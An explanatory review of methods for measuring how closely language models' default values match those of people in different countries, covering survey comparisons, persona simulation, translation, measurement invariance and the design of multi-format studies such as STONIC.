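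National figures also don't show which of a country's people a model resembles. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, Ghent University, 2026) compared the default answers of ten models (counting Mistral Medium 3.5 twice, at two reasoning settings) with those of 50,116 people from 29 European countries and Israel who took the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times in English and kept its most common answer. They dropped eight questions that at least one model had never answered, many of them on controversial topics. They then gave each respondent a partial-credit score for similarity to each model.

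Within Europe, the models tended to be more closely aligned with richer, better-educated and less religious people. Swedes were the closest to the models and Bulgarians the furthest away, with a gap of 0.090 between them. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, and people living comfortably on their income scored 0.039 higher than those finding it very difficult. The gap between women and men was only 0.010.

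A respondent's country explained between 7.3% (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual scores. For the other models, it explained 15 to 22%. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and social characteristics combined explained 28 to 43%, so most of the variation came from differences between people that these factors don't capture.

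Country averages might differ only because some countries have more graduates or more religious people. To check, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The spread of the averages hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, their standard deviation fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

These percentages describe how similar people are to a model, not how similar they are to one another. If a model answers 3, someone who answered 1 and someone who answered 5 get the same score. Two countries with opposite views could also get the same score. Mistral Large often chose the middle option, which may be why country mattered least for its scores. Choosing the middle also avoids large errors, since it is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer. Mistral Large had the second-highest average score of the ten models (0.71), while GPT-5.5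 had only 0.58.

The choice of questions also affects the results. The full set covered topics such as climate policy, gender equality and trust. When the researchers used only Schwartz's 21 items, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. Questions about current issues may partly capture a country's politics and media, so using them will produce larger national differences than using questions about abstract values.

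Telling a model whom to imitate doesn't necessarily make it reproduce the differences between individuals. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) gave two small models the profiles of 685 people from each of 30 countries and had them answer 42 questions as those people. When the profiles included only sex, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding details such as education, income and politics brought no consistent improvement.

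Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.028. A simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21, although such facts are weak predictors of opinions. A repeated run showed that 95% of the variation among one country's simulated people was random.

Wang also estimated each country's averages from its neighbours' real survey answers, without a language model. The typical error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the main simulation. The models didn't have the neighbours' answers, but a researcher who wants to replace a survey in one country often will. The models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are also old and small. The newer models that Daryani and colleagues tested were fairly good at estimating national averages, but their results don't show whether newer models are better at imitating individuals.

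### Higher alignment, smaller differences

Developers can also train a model on survey answers to bring it closer to particular cultures. In *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), the researchers trained six open models with four to nine billion parameters on World Values Survey data from 14 countries. They then had the models answer as specific people from those countries, and measured two things:

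alignment = average similarity between the model's answer as a person and that person's real answer

diversity = average of 1 − similarity between the model's answers as two people from different countries

Similarity is the partial-credit score, and both measures are multiplied by 100. If a model answers 2 on a five-point scale as a Nigerian teacher and 4 as an Australian teacher, the two answers have a similarity of 0.5 and count as 50 in the diversity average.

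Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points. The models' diversity scores ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before training and were all below 11 afterward, compared with 37.9 for real people. In one version of Gemma 2, alignment rose by 2.2 points while diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so the model gave almost the same answers whichever person it was simulating. People chose an average of 3.6 different options per question, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 for the trained models.

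The human figure of 37.9, however, includes differences between individuals as well as between cultures, so it isn't a fair target. If two countries both had the divided population from the earlier example, half of all cross-border pairs would be at opposite ends of the scale, and diversity would be 50 even though the countries were identical. Subtracting the average difference between people from the same country would give a better measure of cultural difference.

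Even a perfectly informed model would have a diversity below 37.9 if it gave its best guess for each person. The profiles listed only country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and people who share all of these still disagree, so best guesses vary less than real answers. But this can't explain a diversity of 0.5, because countries such as Nigeria, China and Australia clearly differ on some of the questions.

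When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that on ordered scales the models default to a safe option close to most people's answers, but the models' choice here wasn't the safe one. An option that more than half of people choose is always the median, so "trust somewhat" would have earned more partial credit. The collapse in the models' answers is real, but its cause is unclear. The study also used only one form of training, in which models learn to copy example answers, and other forms may flatten differences less.

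### Personal values and perceived expectations

The question "What do Japanese people value?" can mean what they find important themselves or what they think Japanese society expects. Surveys often mix the two. For example, the World Values Survey asks both how important God is in the respondent's own life and whether more respect for authority would be good for society.

Re3Culture asked the same participants to give their own priorities in one task and, in another, to describe what their community generally recognises or expects, even where they disagreed. The two profiles were similar but not identical, and the difference can't come from sampling because the same people supplied both.

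When language models simulated members of these communities, the simulated profiles were closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values in nearly all the cultures. The researchers suggest that models reproduce widely visible ideas about a culture more readily than its members' actual priorities. This fits how models learn, since they train on a great deal of text about what "the Japanese" are like. The prompt may also contribute, because a request to answer as a member of a culture can be read as a request for that culture's typical view.

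The better profile to compare a model with depends on the use. Someone who asks how to decline a senior colleague's invitation in Seoul needs to know what others expect, while a researcher who simulates a survey needs people's own answers. If a study doesn't record whether participants gave their own views or described what others expect, readers can't tell whether a model has understood the culture or repeated common beliefs about it.

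Re3Culture also compared the average profiles of different groups. Demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, and whole cultures by 0.354, which suggests that age, sex, region and ethnicity matter almost as much as nationality. But part of the gap between demographic groups is probably noise, because smaller groups have noisier averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, two random groups of 30 people from the same population will differ by about 0.2 on average, while two groups of 175, roughly the sample size per country, will differ by less than 0.1. Re3Culture doesn't claim that its sample is nationally representative.

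### Language and translation

Researchers often prompt a model in a country's main language and treat the answers as its view of that country. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, did this because real users seldom state their nationality. They asked nine models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic. Another model labelled each imagined reply as for, against or unclear. Seven replies in favour, one against and two unclear gave a score of 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. The researchers then compared the scores across topics with the shares of real people who were in favour.

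Rystrøm and colleagues counted a model as US-centric in a language if its answers matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people natively speak that language. All nine models were US-centric in English and Portuguese, one was in Danish, and none was in Dutch. The researchers suggest that Danish and Dutch text is more culturally uniform because each language is spoken mainly in one country.

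However, Rystrøm and colleagues had found almost the opposite in an earlier version of the paper with six models.

| Language | US-centric models, earlier version | US-centric models, published version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Danish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
| Dutch | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |

The three extra models can't explain the reversal in Portuguese, where the result went from none of the models to all of them. Between the two versions, the researchers also replaced the model that labelled the replies and revised how they coded the survey questions. The labelling model in the published version was better checked, and agreed with human labels on 91% of 200 statements. Still, a finding that reverses when the scoring procedure changes is weak support for a theory about languages, especially with only four languages.

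The study's main conclusion, that a model's command of a language doesn't guarantee cultural alignment, is more secure. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills were also better aligned in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, better language skills went with lower alignment in English and Portuguese.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* separates the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of naming a culture. It draws on 332,640 model answers to 63 questions from Hofstede and the World Values Survey. Naming a culture improved alignment more than switching to its language, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

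Language changes some answers, but not in a consistent direction. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 16 languages and found that the direction and size of the effect on political answers depended on the topic. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) likewise found language-specific answers only on certain questions. Such effects can cancel out when averaged over many topics, so researchers should report them for each question. Differences between languages also don't have to match differences between countries. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), a model's moral judgements varied with the language but didn't preserve the moral diversity found across countries.

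Translating a prompt can change its connotations. A word for "obedience", for example, may sound harsher in one language than in another. For *LLMs and Cultural Values*, first-language speakers edited every translation, which removes clear errors but can't make all connotations equal. Researchers can estimate the remaining effect of wording by using two independent translations into the same language. If answers differ as much between the two translations as they do between languages, wording is a more likely cause than culture. If a survey has an official translation, using it gives the model the same question that the survey's respondents got.

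### Measurement invariance

Even a faithfully translated question may not measure the same thing in every country. A question has measurement invariance if people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer in every country, apart from random error. Suppose Jordanians and Finns respect authority equally, but Jordanians choose answers one point higher because strong agreement is the polite response. A model that matches the Finnish average will then be a point away from the Jordanian average, even though the two groups respect authority equally.

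Researchers test whether a questionnaire measures a value the same way in each country in three steps. They check whether the same items belong together in each country (configural invariance), whether each item is as strongly related to the value in one country as in another (metric invariance), and whether people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers in each country (scalar invariance). National averages are comparable only if all three hold.

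Surveys often fail tests of measurement invariance. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who found that the World Values Survey's value scales lack even the first two kinds of invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They also cite Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, who found metric invariance for the Schwartz items in the European Social Survey. Wightman and colleagues conclude that the concepts are stable enough for their study. That is somewhat optimistic, because they compare the answers themselves, which requires scalar invariance.

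Christian Welzel, who helped create the cultural map, and colleagues think strict tests demand too much. The tests are based on how items correlate within each country, and these correlations can weaken when most people give similar answers. If nearly all Swedes rate both homosexuality and divorce at 9 or 10 out of 10, their answers have little room to vary together, even if they understand the questions as others do. Welzel and colleagues put more weight on whether national scores are related to other features of countries as theory predicts, and argue that scales which fail the strict tests can still pass this one.

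Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations can distort conclusions, and that statistical methods exist for answers bunched at the end of a scale. They also argue that scores aren't necessarily comparable just because they relate to other features of countries as expected. A scale could exaggerate the difference between rich and poor countries and still correlate strongly with wealth, perhaps more strongly than an accurate scale would.

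Meuleman and colleagues have the stronger case for studies of language models. Welzel's test mainly supports the ranking of countries, and a ranking can stay the same despite errors that move a country's average by half a point. Cultural alignment scores usually depend on the distance between a model's answers and a country's, and a half-point error directly changes that distance. Claims that a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan are safer when they hold across many differently worded items, because those items are less likely to share the same distortion.

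Invariance can also fail between people and models. European Social Survey respondents saw cards with labelled scales, but Wang gave the models only a range of numbers for 39 of the 42 questions. The models' answers roughly reversed the true order of countries on 11 questions, and on 10 of these a higher number meant less of what was being asked about. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

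When Wang described the ends of the scale in words, the reversal largely disappeared. Naming the country had made the results worse on this kind of question without labels, but with labels it improved them on 8 of the 10 questions tested. The models had associated the right attitudes with the countries but reversed the direction of the scale, so without the labels they would have appeared to associate each country with the opposite attitudes.

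## Assembling a combined study and deciding what to merge

A combined study gives the same models the same situations in several formats. Any difference in the results is then more likely to come from the format than if the study had compared a survey question about society with an office task. Choosing the rules before seeing the results also makes researchers less likely to unintentionally favour the conclusion they expected.

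### From the claim to matched situations

Suppose a team wants to know whether ten models defer to authority more as Egyptians do or more as Americans do. It first writes down the claim it might publish: when the prompt names no country, the model's deference to authority at work and in the family is closer to that of American adults than to that of Egyptian adults. To support this claim, the team must measure each model's default orientation and compare it with people's. To claim that the methods rank models in the same order, it would need many more than ten models.

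The team then names the population it sampled. If it recruits people online, that population is internet users in Egypt and the United States, and the team should state this in its published claim.

The team then defines the construct. Deference, for example, might mean following an instruction from someone with a recognised right to give it when one would otherwise have acted differently. This definition excludes politeness. It also excludes a model's habit of obeying its user, as long as someone other than the user gives the order in each situation.

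The team writes 40 situations, 20 set at work and 20 in families. In one, a manager tells a new accountant to use a filing system that the accountant thinks is slow. Each situation has two defensible actions, such as using the system as told or asking to use another. The descriptions of the two actions should be equally long and equally cautious in tone, and people in Egypt and the United States should find the actions about equally sensible. Egyptians write half of the situations and Americans write the other half, which reduces the risk that all of them reflect one country's idea of authority.

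Every situation then appears in three tasks:

- The model rates how much one of the two actions resembles what it would do. Half of the situations show the deferential action and half the independent one, so a preference for high ratings cancels out.
- It chooses between the two actions, once in each order.
- It sees no actions and says in its own words what the person should do and why.

With five wordings and two languages, Arabic and English, each model gets 400 rating prompts (40 × 5 × 2), 800 choice prompts and 400 free-answer prompts, before any repeats. Ten models therefore produce 16,000 answers. Adding a second value, such as thrift, would double that number but help detect errors that the methods share.

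The five wordings may change only the text around the situation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that a paraphrase that changes the construct, for instance by adding a criterion, is a different instrument. "What should she do to keep her job?" adds a criterion to "What should she do?", so the two don't count as wordings of the same question.

### Dividing the budget

Each answer costs money, so the team has to decide whether to pay for more situations, more wordings or more repeats. If N situations each appear in V wordings with R repeats, and the sources of error are independent, then

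error variance of a model's average = situation variance ÷ N + wording variance ÷ V + repeat variance ÷ (N × V × R)

Repeats reduce only the last term, which is usually tiny already because it is also divided by N and V. The table shows the typical error of the average, in points, for three ways to allocate 200 answers, the number that one rating task in one language requires. It assumes a score from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points between situations and 10 between repeats. The standard deviation between wordings is 10 points in the middle column and 2 in the last.

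| Division of 200 answers | Wording matters a lot | Wording matters little |
|---|---|---|
| 40 situations, 1 wording, 5 repeats | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| 40 situations, 5 wordings, 1 answer each | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 200 situations, 1 wording, 1 answer each | 10.1 | 2.5 |

Repeating the question is never the best choice here. Whether to add wordings or situations depends on the size of each source of error, which a small pilot can estimate. (If people and models answer the same situations, part of the situation variance drops out of the comparison, since a situation that invites deference raises everyone's score.)

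*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this kind of planning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the error variance, and wording for less than 3%. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as allocating the same budget based on a pilot study. Wording probably matters more for values, because a change of tone moved some models far on the cultural map, so the team shouldn't copy MMLU's proportions.

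Reversing the order of the options should also take priority over repeating the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 judged answers either six times in the same order or three times with the positions swapped, at equal cost. Its agreement with people was 60.9% with repeats alone and slightly higher, 62.5%, with swapping. In another analysis they cite, increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

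There are two exceptions. A claim about the distribution of a model's answers, and not just their average, needs many samples per question, as Libovický found. Some tasks may also need more repeats than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to divide a budget between tasks and repeats. On a programming benchmark, this method gave narrower confidence intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations.

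The LLM judge may be the largest source of error for open-ended answers. When Messing had several models rate the safety of 141 responses, terms involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the error variance. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

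Adding more situations can't make up for having only one judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if a judge consistently favours one model's answers, the resulting error stays the same size however many items the test has, and only adding judges reduces it. Having one judge score the same answers twice doesn't check the judge's quality either. In a pilot with 20 responses, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports identical scores both times, which gives a perfect reliability of 1.000 that a bad judge could get too.

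### Rules to fix before the results

The team next decides how to handle missing answers. It might require scorable answers to at least 80% of the prompts in each task, language and setting, and report anything below that as unmeasured. It should count refusals separately from unreadable replies, because the two have different causes. In Didenko and colleagues' English data, only 51 of 2,658 missing answers were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable.

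A coverage rule, which excludes models with too few usable answers, can change which models a study is about. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used five instruments to ask eight models about 15 outcomes that might affect them, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers and dropped out of the main analysis. The format also affected coverage, with 92.3% of answers usable when the prompt described intensity in words and 71.9% when it asked for an exchange rate between outcomes.

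People in both countries then do the same three tasks. The team could recruit 600 people per country and give each person 12 different situations, four per task. Each situation would get 60 answers per task from each country. The error in a country's average share of deferential choices would be between 1 and 2 percentage points, depending on how similar each person's choices are to one another. The same judges should score the human and model essays without knowing which are which, and human coders in each country should check a sample.

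Before collecting the main data, the team registers its analysis, ideally with an outside registry that records the date. Hung committed the analysis rules to the study's own repository before the run began, and notes that this does not count as public preregistration. One of these rules, which applies to any combined study, is that all scores must be coded in the same direction. If two instruments still correlate negatively, the researcher must check for an accidentally reversed scale before calling the result a disagreement.

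The last rule concerns merging. Averaging over wordings and option orders within one task is safe if they leave the construct unchanged. Averaging over the three tasks is not automatically safe, and the team might allow it for a model only if

- every task meets the coverage rule
- Egyptians and Americans differ in the same direction in every task
- the model is closer to the same country in every task
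- the result survives leaving out either setting or either language.

The second condition tests the tasks, not the model. If Egyptians and Americans give equally deferential free answers, those answers can't show which group a model resembles.

A study with dozens of instruments can test more directly whether they belong together. Desai and colleagues correlated every pair of benchmarks covering three concepts, then checked how well a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted those correlations. If a shared format is the better predictor, an average of instruments with that format mostly measures the format. For their main correlations, they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families of models, since two versions of Llama are not independent cases.

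### STONIC's tasks and checks

In August 2026, Chetvergov and colleagues used much of this procedure in STONIC. They took 5,144 situations from four existing collections, or banks. One bank had 104 social situations with five written responses each. The other three had 3,000 conflicts about AI policy, 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 680 short moral choices, all with two responses each. They tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Twenty were trained to follow instructions, and 15 were base models, which only continue a text.

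| Task | What the model does | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Says how similar one response is to its own thoughts, using one of six phrases | 10,600 |
| Choice | Picks one of two responses, with every pair in both orders | 12,160 |
| Free answer | Says what should be done and why, without seeing the responses | 5,144 |
| Questionnaire | Answers Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire | 40 |

This makes 27,944 requests per configuration. In an additional own-answer task, each model chose between its free answer and every written response, again in both orders.

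Chetvergov and colleagues count a result as supported only if it passes several checks. In every bank that the claim covers, at least 80% of the answers must be usable, and they must come from at least 80 situations. The overall effect must be positive and statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It must also be positive in at least three of the four banks and stay positive when any one bank is left out. Each bank has equal weight, so the 3,000 AI conflicts don't affect the overall result more than the 104 social situations do.

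Ratings predicted choices in 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data. In those ten, the median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Chance is 50%, and ties pull the figure towards it. If 30% of the pairs were tied, for example, the models would have followed their ratings in about 83% of the untied pairs.

The other seven configurations must have failed on coverage, because all 17 had a positive effect in every bank and passed the significance test. The seven are therefore not counterexamples. Another 18 configurations, 14 of them base models, had too little data for an estimate. The 10 out of 17 therefore reflects how often models answered in a usable form, and is little evidence of how often ratings and choices conflict.

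Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second, by up to 16 percentage points.

All 17 configurations that met the requirements for the own-answer task preferred their own answers to the written responses. The median score was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always chose the written response) to +1 (always chose its own answer), where 0 means the choice changed with the order of the two answers. This is STONIC's strongest result, but it may have little to do with values. The free answers explain why an action is right, while some of the written responses only name an action, so the models may be choosing whichever answer gives reasons. Having each model choose between its own answer and an equally detailed one from another model would test this.

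### Why STONIC's authors did not merge the results

To compare the tasks, Chetvergov and colleagues turned the results of each into a profile of Schwartz's ten values. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between the profiles from ratings and choices, 0.43 between those from ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between those from choices and free answers.

The rating and choice profiles agree more closely partly because they share scoring errors. Both rely on the values that software identified in the same written responses. If the software mistook a response about safety for one about conformity, the mistake entered both profiles and could make them look more alike. The free answers are different texts with their own scoring errors, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.43 probably overstates how much models change when they write freely.

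The researchers scored the free answers in five ways. In two of them, a program extracted value statements and either ValueLlama or a classifier called DeBERTa labelled them. Two others applied DeBERTa directly, one to each sentence and one to the whole text. The fifth used a model called FULCRA. ValueLlama and FULCRA also indicate whether the text supports or opposes a value, while DeBERTa only detects whether a value is present.

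| Scorer | Answers with any value found | Answers with several values | Same top value as DeBERTa by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, then ValueLlama | 53.1% | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| Extraction, then DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.3% | 58.8% |
| DeBERTa by sentence | 97.1% | 1.1% | – |
| DeBERTa on the whole text | 97.1% | 12.6% | 82.2% |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | 32.1% |

The main analysis used ValueLlama, which found no value in almost half of the answers. In a sample of eight such answers that DeBERTa had scored strongly, all eight explicitly stated a value. Three people also labelled 200 answers. ValueLlama scored a value that most of them had seen in an answer higher than one they hadn't only 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Extraction followed by DeBERTa reached 78.4%, and FULCRA reached 89.3% on the 91 answers it had scored. The people agreed only moderately with one another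 (a kappa of 0.415), so their labels are an imperfect standard.

No configuration reached 80% coverage of value labels in all four banks, so Chetvergov and colleagues report the profiles separately instead of pooling them. This failure depends partly on their choice of scorer. FULCRA would probably have passed the coverage rule for the free answers, but passing would have meant little because it found several values in nearly every answer, usually with the top two almost tied. The scorers also often disagree about which value an answer expresses, which is a better reason not to pool the profiles.

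Averaging results across methods would hide disagreements like one from GLM-4.7 Flash. In one situation, the model gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, chose a different response when comparing the options in pairs, and recommended a divorce attorney when answering in its own words.

### The near-zero correlation with the questionnaire

Didenko and colleagues justify using a single format partly by citing STONIC's median correlation of 0.037 between questionnaire and free-text profiles across 14 configurations. The figure is correct, and STONIC's appendix also shows that the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.46, with eight of the 14 positive.

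However, this comparison changes both the content and the format. The questionnaire's items are about people who hold particular values, and none corresponds to any of the 5,144 situations, so Chetvergov and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. The free answers correlated at 0.43 with ratings and 0.50 with choices about the same situations.

Universalism, the value that includes equality and protecting nature, ranked second on the questionnaire and ninth in the free answers. ValueLlama detected it in only 4.5% of the answers, but nearly always with approval. This suggests that the content of the prompts matters a lot, since the situations may have given models few reasons to mention universalism. Across the ten values, the average questionnaire and free-text profiles have a rank correlation of 0.15, which rises to 0.37 without universalism. The increase is only a hint, because removing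 the value that fits worst will always raise a correlation, but it shows how much one value can affect the result. The low correlation across all ten values is a good reason not to average a questionnaire with unrelated essays, but it is only weak evidence against using several formats.

STONIC also has no national comparison. It measures general values in English, in open-weight models only, with one sample per prompt and little variation in wording. A cultural study would have to add situations on which specific countries differ, prompts in those countries' languages, and people from each country who do the same tasks as the models. It would also need to check that the situations and scoring work equally well in each country.

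### Three results from the authority study

The invented study of deference includes these additions. The table shows possible average scores for the two countries and three of the ten models. A score of 100 means fully deferential.

| | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 68 | 64 | 61 |
| United States | 45 | 41 | 43 |
| Model A | 47 | 38 | 44 |
| Model B | 66 | 40 | 42 |
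| Model C | 49 | 43 | 41, with 55% scorable |

The countries differ by about 20 points in every task. That is enough to tell which country a model is closer to if the model's average has an error of about 5 points, as in the earlier example with five wordings. A 5-point difference between the countries would be too small.

Model A is closer to the Americans in all three tasks. If this also holds in both languages and both settings, the team can make its original claim and may merge the three scores.

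Model B rates deference almost as highly as Egyptians do, but chooses and advises like Americans. A general tendency to give high ratings can't explain this, because half of the rated actions showed independence rather than deference. The model may rate obeying highly when that action is presented alone, but favor speaking up when it is given an alternative or generates one. The team can report the result for each method, but can't say whether the model's deference is closer to that of Egyptians or Americans in general.

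Model C looks similar to Model A, but almost half of its free answers can't be scored. If those could fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the true average of its free answers is between 23 and 68, a range that includes both countries' averages. The team can claim only that Model C is closer to Americans in ratings and choices.

### One score, a profile or a limited claim

The team can report these results in three ways.

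| Report | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average | 43 | 49 | 44 |
| Profile by method | 47, 38, 44 | 66, 40, 42 | 49, 43, unmeasured |
| Claim limited to where the methods agree | Closer to Americans in all three tasks | Closer to Americans in choices and free answers | Closer to Americans in ratings and choices |

The average makes Model B look slightly more deferential than an American, which it isn't in any of the three tasks. The profile keeps all the information but leaves readers to interpret it. The limited claim is the easiest to defend, but for Model B it must be reported with the conflicting ratings. Otherwise the team could pick whichever two methods agreed and ignore the third.

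There is still a case for a single score. A ministry buying one chatbot has to rank the candidates, and if researchers give it three numbers per model, it will combine them somehow, perhaps without noticing. Governments have long used composite scores to compare countries, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives technical guidelines for building them. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles, 2022) accepts that an index simplifies reality but defends it as a way to communicate and to focus debate.

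The drawback of a single score is that the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose an Egyptian ministry wants the model closest to Egyptians and is choosing between Model B and Model D, which scores 52, 55 and 50. With equal weights, Egypt averages 64, D 52 and B 49, so D is closer. If ratings count for half of the score, Egypt averages 65, B 54 and D 52, so B is closer. Anyone who publishes a single score should therefore publish the weights and show whether other reasonable weights change the ranking.

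A score can also mix agreement with missing data. Chetvergov and colleagues calculated an exploratory consistency score for 17 configurations, in which Qwen3.6 27B came first with 53 out of 100. One part of the score multiplies coverage by the similarity of two profiles. A model whose profiles match perfectly in half of the situations and are unreadable in the rest gets 0.5 for that part, and so does a model with full coverage and unrelated profiles. The final ranking was nearly the same with all five text scorers (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), but it had little room to change because every version of the score included the same comparison of ratings with choices and had similar coverage.

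Averaging more instruments would make a single score more reliable, but it might take a great many. In Hung's study, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the instrument. With five instruments, a model's profile had a reliability of 0.348, which corresponds to a signal-to-error ratio of 0.348 ÷ 0.652 = 0.53. A reliability of 0.80 needs a ratio of 4, about 7.5 times as high, and therefore about 38 instruments. Only five models stayed in the analysis, however, and the instruments included forced choices, thresholds and exchange rates, which may not all measure the same kind of preference. Matched tasks about one cultural value might need far fewer.

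Even a perfectly reliable score can serve some users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) examines LMArena, which uses people's votes to rank models by a single quality score for all users. If 60% of users like one kind of model and 40% another, the majority's favourites can take all the top places. A single score for "global cultural alignment" would have the same problem, since a model that suits the countries with the most weight could rank first and still suit Egyptians poorly.

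A buyer who knows how people will use the model can compare models on the method closest to that use, which is better than averaging across methods. If the ministry's chatbot will mostly give advice, the closest method is the free answers, where D's score of 50 is nearer than B's 42 to the Egyptian score of 61. The ratings, on which B does so well, hardly matter for a chatbot that gives advice.
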